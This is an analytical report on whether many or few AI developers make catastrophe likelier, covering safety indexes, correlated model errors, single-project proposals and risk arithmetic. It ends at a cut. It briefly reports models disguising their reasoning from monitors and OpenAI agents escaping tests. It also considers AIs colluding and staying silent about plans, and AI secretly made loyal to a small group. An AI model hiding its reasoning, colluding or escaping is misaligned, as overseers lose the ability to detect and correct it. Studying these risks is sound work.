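The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers' safety work. The institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For their preparations against extreme risks, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed. The grades are opinions, but the evidence behind them also shows which methods each company uses. The last column counts published research relevant to extreme risks, from 2023 to May 2026:

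| Developer | Main safety methods | Checks on models used inside the company | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings; continuous testing; overlapping safeguards | Plans to log all critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | Training for alignment, backed by security measures in case it fails; interpretability; structured arguments that a model is safe | Will add safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it judges the risk too high | 40 |
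| OpenAI | Layers of safeguards; methods meant to scale with capability; keeping a model's written reasoning honest enough to monitor | A strong model reviews what coding agents do, including their reasoning | 28 |
| Meta | A written description of intended behaviour, with tests of whether models follow it | Regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | 9 |
| Z.ai | Keeping reasoning readable by people; the rest of its strategy is unpublished | Keeps logs and looks for abnormal activity | 0 |
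| Alibaba Cloud | No published strategy for extreme risks | No published plan | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | No current strategy found | No published plan | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 90% of these publications, and four of the nine companies published nothing of this kind. The count doesn't measure quality or include secret work, but it suggests that the companies are not making nine separate attempts to solve the problem.

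The three leaders have different priorities, but their methods overlap. All of them study models' internal workings, use some models to supervise others, and look for warning signs in models' written reasoning. One of the index's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention", and another doubted that written reasoning reveals how a model reaches its answers. Mills reported that some unreleased models had learned to disguise their reasoning. If other advanced models learn to do the same, all three companies will lose the same safeguard.

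Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also train AI safety researchers through the same programme, MATS. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly mentor one group there, and Google DeepMind has its own. The two groups cover the same six topics. This is a good way to train people and spread knowledge, but it makes the companies' approaches less likely to fail independently.

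### Do their models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure builds on an older one that removes this effect:

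(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, the older measure would give (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

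Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was because better models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

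Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's answers when the two were less alike. But models' mistakes were becoming more similar as their capabilities improved. This is a problem for companies that use AI to monitor AI, because a monitor may overlook errors that it would make itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. Part of the similarity may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models are more likely to choose them.

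Both studies tested mostly factual knowledge and reasoning, and models can make the same mistakes in chemistry without sharing dangerous aims. For example, models from different companies behaved very differently in Pham and colleagues' racing game, although their choices also depended heavily on their instructions. There is little direct evidence on whether different developers' alignment methods would fail together. The two studies still give a developer some reason to use a rival's model as a monitor, since models from the same company make more similar errors than models from different companies.

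### Variety without more developers

One large project could give each of the four methods in the example to a separate team, instead of four competing companies each trying one. The project would then already have any method that worked. If it could recognise a working method, it would have a 59% chance of using one, compared with 20% for the winner among secretive rivals. It would also avoid the extra risk of catastrophe that comes with each additional developer.

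If there were only one project, its leaders could end every unpopular line of research at once. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to more practical goals, partly because earlier methods had given only an incomplete understanding. That may well have been the right decision. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been aiming to have interpretability tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems, and if Google DeepMind had been the only developer, its decision might have ended much of the more ambitious work. Teams in one project would also probably study the same family of models, so they could all miss a problem that appears only in another family.

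A single project could reduce these dangers by guaranteeing some teams' budgets for several years, whatever its leaders thought of their methods. It could also have those teams hire separately and test their methods on other companies' models. Companies rarely do these things, particularly in a race, but they are much easier than building another developer.

Outside researchers are another source of variety, and several companies already support them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind distributes $5–15 million a year for safety research, and that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an independent alignment fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic offers four-month fellowships and usually $1,000 in credits for using its models. These sums are small for companies this size. OpenAI's contribution is one four-thousandth of the $30 billion it was reportedly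 trying to raise in the autumn.

Access is a bigger problem than money for some kinds of research. Outsiders can examine and retrain the downloadable models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, and DeepSeek also publishes versions from partway through training. But Anthropic and OpenAI give only a few trusted testers deep access to their models. An outsider may therefore develop a method that works on an open model and never find out whether it works on the systems that matter most.

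AI agents could also make many more attempts possible, as Anthropic showed when it used them to find ways of reducing misbehaviour. A thousand copies of one model could test far more ideas than a small human team, but they may all overlook the same ones. Using models from several companies and letting human researchers choose some of the directions would give more variety than adding copies.

Funders can direct effort towards methods that companies neglect. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* recommends that funding bodies coordinate research topics and that companies be required to share their research. A funder could pay for work on safety methods that don't rely on written reasoning, and a disclosure rule would help the findings reach whichever developer is ahead. An independent research group with good access to existing models would probably contribute more to the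 search for a safe method than another company that trained its models the same way as the existing ones and published no safety research.

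## Do several developers keep one from dominating?

An independent research group can help search for a safe method, but it can't stop a company that controls the world's most powerful AI from doing as it likes. Many people hope that rival developers could stop it. Whether they are right depends on what might dominate, which could be an organisation, a kind of AI system, or a view of safety.

An organisation could gain so much power that nobody could resist it, perhaps by using AI to outcompete every other business or to seize a government. To protect against this, several organisations that don't control one another need AI of similar strength. It doesn't matter much whether they train their models in the same way.

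If one kind of AI system came into use everywhere, a single fault could affect hospitals, banks and armies on the same day. Having several developers reduces this risk only if their systems differ. Ten companies that adapt the same downloaded model share its faults, while a single company could in principle run several models with little in common.

A single view of safety could also set the rules for everybody. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), an essay by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns that a few companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced AI and which research is permissible. More developers won't prevent this if they all must pass the same safety test. Regulators, academics and companies that can challenge the test help more. Any common rule imposes one view on everyone,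 but to different degrees. A limit on speed leaves developers free to choose their own safety methods, whereas a law requiring a particular method would spread that method's flaws to every developer.

Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse. If most of the world's businesses switched to the same free, downloadable model, they would depend less on any one company but would all be exposed to that model's faults.

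### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to Google. In a May 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023) quotes an account of a dinner discussion about whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. The diners chose many, reasoning that competing systems would act as checks on one another.

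Altman explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy that December. He said that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't. He thought many AIs would probably stop an occasional bad actor in the same way, but nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. In its founding statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

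For this to work, most AIs must have good owners who can control them, and the defenders' AIs must be about as strong as the attackers'. Defence must also be feasible. A thousand well-behaved AIs may not be able to stop one that has designed a new disease, because a disease can spread faster than anybody can make and distribute a vaccine.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that OpenAI's founders were worried about the wrong kind of developer. They had discussed Dr Evil, who uses AI for bad ends, but Alexander was more afraid of Dr Amoral, who skips testing to finish first. Dr Good, who tests his AI for years, would lose a fair race against Dr Amoral. If Dr Good also publishes his discoveries, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the AI on at once, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used.

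Alexander allowed that many AIs might check one another if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he thought AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human level within about a month (a "hard takeoff"). That would leave no time for a balance between owners to develop, and if nobody knew how to control such an AI, sharing it would only give more people the chance to lose control. He was less worried about monopoly, because he expected the government to break up any company that was becoming too powerful. The government may be less willing to do that if the company is its partner.

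His objection is mainly to giving the technology away, not to having several developers. Rival companies that keep their work secret still race, but they don't hand their discoveries to Dr Amoral. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander says he made the objection before he knew how much AI would depend on compute and training, when he assumed it would consist of algorithms that could leak. People who download a model today can use it, but they can't use it to become a leading developer. The best downloadable models are about six months behind the best closed ones, so if developers could align the closed models, they would have about six months to prepare for dangerous downloadable ones. He adds that nobody yet knows how to align either kind.

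OpenAI's founders took the original objection seriously. In January 2016, Sutskever answered an email that linked to Alexander's post. He restated the danger of helping an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) released the emails after Musk sued the company.

The need for money also changed OpenAI. By its own account, it realised in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and planned a for-profit company to raise them. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board. OpenAI says it refused because it believed no individual should have absolute control. Musk left in February 2018. The dispute helped lead to another developer, xAI, which OpenAI says he started in March 2023.

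OpenAI now puts more emphasis on having many users than on having many developers. Altman writes in his principles that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold its power in a decentralised way, and he much prefers the second. The Decoder, an AI news site, points out that he omits a third possibility, a variety of competing providers. Widespread access to good AI helps people investigate and compete with powerful organisations. But a company can raise its prices, change its model or cut customers off, and customers can do little about it unless they have another supplier. Altman also wants democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI. That could restrain OpenAI, but he doesn't explain how it would work.

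### One Western project or several

Some people have proposed merging the West's AGI companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how this would affect racing, power and information security.

Merging the Western companies into one project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also calm the race, and because competition gives companies some reasons to be careful. Companies scrutinise one another's systems, for example, and publish safety research to look more responsible.

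The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips could lengthen America's lead and give it more time to pause later. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project down. China might also merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan. And if America had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead they were.

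The effect on power is much clearer. Rival companies employ experts who can recognise malpractice and have reason to expose it, and competition makes the companies sell good models quickly and cheaply. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the two would be less able to restrain each other. Hadshar and Davidson fear that this would make a coup easier. Somebody might secretly train the AI to be loyal to a small group, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice.

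A well-designed project could reduce this danger by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly would sell access only because of a policy its leaders could reverse, whereas a company with rivals has to sell access to survive.

A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the government with information security. Hadshar and Davidson think that its model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. Centralising would therefore do more to stop ordinary criminals than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

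Their best guess is that centralising is probably bad on balance because concentrated power is dangerous, but they call this very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if, for example, regulators fail to calm a race between companies, or if only a single project can protect its weights. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that somebody who thinks it much higher would see the case differently.

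Whether merging lowers the overall risk can depend on how likely an AI takeover is to begin with. Suppose, as an invented example, that merging would cut the risk of a takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, merging removes two points of risk and adds three, a net increase of one point. If it is 40%, merging removes eight points and adds three, a net reduction of five. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging would reduce the takeover risk significantly, but a pessimist about alignment who disagreed on that point could share their fears about power and still want one project.

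They think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are, and they suggest two compromises. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share them with private companies to adapt and sell. That would spread power, but every product would inherit the same faults. Alternatively, several developers could continue, but a central body would have to approve each significantly more capable model. That would preserve variety among AI systems but subject them all to one body's view of safety.

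### The case for one project

The best argument for a single project is that, without close rivals, it could pause development and use its whole lead for safety work. A company that pauses today gives its lead to its rivals. Most of the race models also predict more danger when there are more developers.

A single project would also be easier to monitor. Skilled outside evaluators are scarce. METR has six staff at Anthropic and would need about 30 to cover five developers equally well, and a secret training run at the developer they watched least closely could still cause a catastrophe. If America and China each had one project, each country could more easily check that the other was keeping to an agreement. Easier monitoring would also help the agreement last, as it does in Gan's model of a pause.

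But monitoring works only if the monitors can stop what they find. The inspectors of a single American project would probably work for the government that ran it, and there would be no rival engineers with a reason to expose a cover-up. If several countries ran the project, each could appoint its own inspectors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. Governments that distrust one another would first have to agree to share the technology, and they may not do so before somebody builds AGI.

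### Would different AI systems check one another?

Even a single project could try to keep any one AI from dominating by building several with different aims. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2026) proposes what it calls agentic neurodivergence, in which one AI might try to produce the best outcomes, another to follow rules, and another to find the truth. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think such AIs could counterbalance one another, and that this is the best available strategy because perfect alignment is impossible.

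Their mathematical argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. An AI could be designed to run some program and do something harmful if that program finishes. A perfect safety checker could determine whether this AI was harmful, and therefore whether the program finishes. Since no program can do that in every case, a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

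The theorem shows only that no method works for every possible AI. Somebody can still prove that a particular AI is safe, just as one can prove that a program that only prints "no" will never print "yes". A developer could refuse to use any system it couldn't verify. The theorem also rules out only certainty, and most people would accept a very small chance of disaster.

If nobody can guarantee how one general AI will behave, nobody can guarantee how a group of them will behave either. Zenil and his co-authors admit that any AI put in charge of the group would be just another uncontrollable agent. The lack of a guarantee is therefore no reason to trust a varied group more than a single AI, and the policy conclusion needs a separate argument.

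An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), argues that if AI agents are independent, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. With five agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But if there is a 2% chance that a fault in shared training data turns them all harmful together, that chance rises to about 2%, or 2,000 times as high. Even if the agents are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five turns harmful, so the risk depends heavily on whether the others can stop it.

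Zenil and his co-authors had AI models hold ten debates on ethical topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set of debates, a human expert tried to provoke mostly proprietary models. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to provoke other open models. The open models changed their opinions far more often and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers regard as a source of resilience. The experiment didn't test whether having several developers keeps one from dominating.

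It could equally be a weakness. In the earlier version, some of the open models often agreed with the provocateurs, who made most of the harmful and very risky proposals. An AI this easy to persuade could join a dangerous one instead of stopping it. The two sets of debates also used different models and provocateurs, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. The results cover only what the models said, so they don't show whether one AI would stop another from doing harm.

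Whether AIs check one another or collude probably depends on what each would gain. Two AIs with different aims might still cooperate against people if each expected to get half of what it wanted. But a secret plan fails if even one of the AIs that know about it tells somebody who can act. If five monitors each have a 30% chance of reporting a plan and decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 17%. If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, that chance is 70%. Variety is more useful for detecting a dangerous AI than for overpowering one, because one honest monitor is enough to raise the alarm. Developers could make such a report more likely by using monitors from different companies and preventing them from communicating secretly.

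### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics of the big AI companies, including investors, have long suspected that rules made in the name of safety will help one or a few organisations dominate. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen said that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", with rules so complicated that only a company with many lawyers could build AI (Fortune, 2023). In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026), a conversation with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, Ben Horowitz defended open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what might happen if a handful of developers dominated AI.

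The economic argument is sound. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but 40% for one that earns $50 million. A rule can therefore drive small companies out of the market even if it was meant only to make AI safer.

Amodei's first pacing essay renewed the suspicion of a commercial motive in September 2026. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2026) argued that leading AI companies lose money on every new customer and can't make it hard for customers to leave. He wrote that a halt to AI development would save them by eliminating the competition. Two days later, in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) added that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and get protection from China. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the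 frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also saw a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

A company's motive doesn't determine whether the danger is real. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks the leading companies may be sincere about pacing even though it would also help them strategically. Doctorow's argument is more persuasive if there is little danger, as he believes. He writes in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. Somebody who disagrees could accept everything he writes about the companies' finances and still want them to slow down.

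People who object to safety rules can have interests of their own. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in companies that would have to obey the rules. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, finds their concern for small companies hollow because Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years. Anthropic also has interests, but having them doesn't refute its warnings or the investors' argument about compliance costs.

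Rules differ in whether they let smaller companies catch up. An expensive licence that every developer must buy protects the leaders. A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models helps smaller companies, because those below the limit can keep advancing until they reach it. A rule that freezes every company at its current speed would preserve the existing order. Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than its development, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. That would be easier on small developers, but it wouldn't prevent accidents before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from the company's tests.

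Distrust of the leading companies can also be a reason for stronger rules. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei compared METR's monitors to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators work only because the government can impose serious penalties. If he is right, public officials should set the pace of AI development, which would also stop the leading companies from writing rules to suit themselves.

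### Preventing dominance or postponing it

Even without such rules, competition may not last. In their 2023 paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. They expected much stronger competition among less capable models. They wanted competition authorities to keep the leading position open to challengers and to stop a monopoly from spreading into the products that businesses build with AI.

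Three years later, several companies are still competing at the frontier, a few months apart. Hadshar and Davidson explain why high costs might leave few developers but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. If the market is worth $300 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each developer $40 billion a year, there is room for seven developers. If the market then triples but the cost rises tenfold, there is room for only two. Competition would probably also lower prices, which would leave room for fewer.

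AI that improves itself could end competition much faster. Suppose that two developers are three months apart, and that AI research goes ten times as fast once a developer has automated it. By the time the follower automates its research, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken 30 months. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI would gradually become a world government in practice. It also considers the possibility that bottlenecks would slow progress and competitors would soon catch up.

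A race among several developers therefore prevents one from dominating only while no lead is decisive. The race may even help produce a winner, because each developer hurries to automate its research before the others do. A balance is more likely to last if governments limit how far the leader can get ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of how the leading project trains and uses its AI, and a requirement to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best models. Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

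That last rule would keep rivals within about a year of the leader if effective compute grew tenfold each year, and within about a month if it grew tenfold each month. The rule therefore keeps the gap in capability from growing when AI progress speeds up. But it also gives very powerful models to every developer that buys them, including any that is less careful than the leader.

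## Can one careless developer undo the caution of the rest?

Several strong developers may keep one another in check, and only one of them may need to succeed in the search for a safe method. The most serious objection to this variety is that a failure by any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### Best shots and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how people's separate efforts combine into something that benefits everyone. Varian illustrates the ways they can combine with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The defence is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. It is a weakest-link good if the city has one wall of uneven height and attackers can climb over the lowest part. Total effort falls between these, with the strength of the wall depending on the sum of everyone's work.

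A safety method is close to a best-shot good, because one team's discovery can protect everyone who adopts it, but avoiding a catastrophe looks more like a weakest-link good.

People have more reason to contribute to a weakest-link good, because nobody can make up for a person who slacks, than to a best-shot good, where each person hopes that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people leave the work to others least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games.

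People in a weakest-link game match one another downwards as well as upwards, which makes that result less encouraging for AI safety. In Varian's model, the participant who gains least from safety, relative to its cost to them, sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from being safer than the least safe participant. Adding identical participants doesn't change that level. If participants differ, each new one may have a weaker incentive than all the others, so the system tends to become less reliable as it grows.

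*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a powerful country may provide a public good alone if it gains enough by it. America could pay for a safety method that the whole world uses, but it can't be careful on behalf of a foreign developer.

### What one careless developer adds

AI accidents don't fit the weakest-link model exactly, because one developer's precautions still help when another takes fewer. Suppose that four developers each build advanced AI. Three of them have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the fourth has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is 0.99³ × 0.8, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that somebody does. The same calculation for other levels of caution gives:

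| Risk from each of the four developers | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% and 20% | 22% |
| 1% each | 4% |
| 0%, 0%, 0% and 20% | 20% |
| 5.75% each | 21% |
| 20% each | 59% |

Making the fourth developer as careful as the others removes 18 percentage points of risk. Making the other three perfect removes only two.

But the fourth developer doesn't undo the others' caution. If they all took as little care as it does, the risk would be 59%. Their precautions are wasted only in the 20% of cases where it causes a catastrophe anyway, so they keep most of their value. A careful developer that cuts its own risk by ten percentage points still cuts the total by about eight. If the fourth developer had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same effort would cut the total by only about one point. The argument that somebody else will cause a catastrophe anyway is therefore a good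 excuse for carelessness only if that is almost certain.

The example also assumes that the careful developers are very careful. If each of them had a 10% risk instead, the total would be 42%. Lowering the fourth developer's risk to 10% would then cut the total by seven points, while lowering the other three to zero would cut it by 22. Nobody knows any real developer's risk, but the best grade that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave for preparing against extreme risks was a D+, so even the leading companies may still have a lot of risk they could remove.

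Unequal caution adds little risk in itself. The four risks in the first row average 5.75%, and four developers who each posed a 5.75% risk would together be almost as dangerous as the four in that row. When risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum, however it is divided among the developers.

Differences in caution between developers matter more if a careless developer can add more risk than a careful one can remove. A developer with a 1% risk can remove only one more percentage point but could add up to 99. Suppose each extra step of caution divides a developer's risk by four and each skipped step multiplies it by four. Two developers at 5% have a combined risk of about 10%. If one takes an extra step and the other skips one, their risks become 1.25% and 20%. The combined risk roughly doubles to 21%, even though their average level of caution hasn't changed.

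### When well-meaning developers disagree

A developer can be dangerous without being greedy or lazy. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any of several people could do something that affects everyone. If each acts whenever they think it would be for the best, people will take the action too often, because the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had at most a couple of dozen rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but his mistake was enough to make them a major pest there.

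Suppose that an action has a true value of V, and that each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F gives the probability that an error is below a certain size, the chance that at least one of N people thinks the action is good is:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Developers who want only what is best for the world can still release a harmful AI model if they misjudge its value. If the true value of release is −1 and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer will wrongly favour release 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 58%.

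In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) imagines an idealistic AI start-up founder who believes they have solved alignment, ignores the few outsiders who know enough to object, and releases a superhuman AI to benefit humanity. The more founders like this there are, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before they decide. They can also allow for the curse privately. A developer's decision to go ahead makes a difference only when all the others have decided against it, which is a reason to doubt its own judgement and demand a higher estimate. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. Or developers can defer to a law, a vote or one chosen member, even if they privately disagree. For five developers, the results would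 be:

| How they decide | A harmful release (−1) goes ahead | A beneficial release (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Each has a veto | Under 1% | 42% |

Deciding by vote is much safer than letting each developer decide independently, and it blocks very few good releases. Giving each developer a veto is safer still but blocks most good releases, so Bostrom and colleagues regard vetoes as the same curse in reverse. Agreements to slow down can have this problem too, because if a pause takes effect only when every developer signs, the developer least in favor of it can prevent it.

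Differences in judgment among developers make a mistake less likely when they must decide together. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes that groups with different beliefs and values jointly govern a powerful AI. One group might accept some risk of extinction to advance its politics, but the other would have no reason to. When each developer can act alone, the same differences make a mistake more likely.

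Scientists have held back together before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which set guidelines for resuming. But they belonged to one profession and worked largely in one country. National laws can't remove the unilateralist's curse from a technology that many countries can develop, because the country most optimistic about it is the most likely to allow it.

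Acting alone isn't always bad. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues who had access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

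Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives a better test of when the curse matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. The curse is dangerous where nothing catches the mistake, especially when the potential disaster is rare, the field is poorly regulated or the technology is new. Armstrong thinks all three will be true of future AI. By this test, developers should worry most about actions they can't reverse, such as publishing a powerful model's weights.

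The calculation also assumes that developers make errors independently. If all five relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% again. When developers think alike, one of them is less likely to make a mistake alone, but if they all make the same mistake, nobody is left to point it out.

### Should every developer build the same kind of AI?

The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Leading developers all train similar neural networks on similar text, and some people who fear a catastrophe consider this lucky. If the developers all use one design, the only risk is that this design is dangerous, whereas with four designs, any of the four could be. Safety researchers also have only one kind of system to understand.

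This conflicts with the usual advice to hedge against a shared mistake. If each design has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the possibilities are:

| | Four copies of one design | Four independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer's AI is dangerous | 10% | 34% |
| All four developers' AIs are dangerous | 10% | 0.01% |

Copies of one design are better if a single dangerous AI can cause a catastrophe, but independent designs are better if a single safe AI can prevent it. In this example, the two are equally risky if safe AIs stop dangerous ones 71% of the time.

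If each design had a 50% chance of being dangerous, safe AIs would need to succeed only 50% of the time for variety to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the usual design will probably end in disaster therefore has more reason to want alternatives, as long as the alternatives aren't even worse.

However, developers that share a design still have some separate risks. An AI agent may escape because one company set up its test environment badly, and each rival training identical agents could independently make the same mistake. Developers can also vary their safeguards without adding new kinds of AI. If two independent monitors watch the same model and each misses 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1%. This variety helps even if a single dangerous AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

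### Defending against a careless developer

Much therefore depends on whether AI built by careful developers can protect people from AI built by a careless one. In the example with risks of 1%, 1%, 1% and 20%, stopping half of the fourth developer's catastrophes would lower the total risk from 22% to 13%. To lower it to 4%, defenders would have to stop 95% of them.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled a contest over newly discovered software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a repair, and then wait up to nine weeks for everyone to install it. Because the defender has more to do, giving both sides better AI doesn't help the defender much. When both sides switched from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks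 rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2 on the model's scale.

The defender did much better with a head start. When it had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the previous model, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and losses fell to 9.5. For a developer that also loses money by waiting, the best policy in the main example was to give defenders the new model 24 weeks before everyone else. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's skills by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

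This defence works only if careful developers are ahead and share their lead with the people who protect everyone else. If a careless rival is three months behind and releases its model immediately, a planned head start of 24 weeks lasts only about 13. Defenders must also be able to stop the danger in time, as they can with many software flaws but perhaps not with an engineered disease.

### Making carelessness expensive

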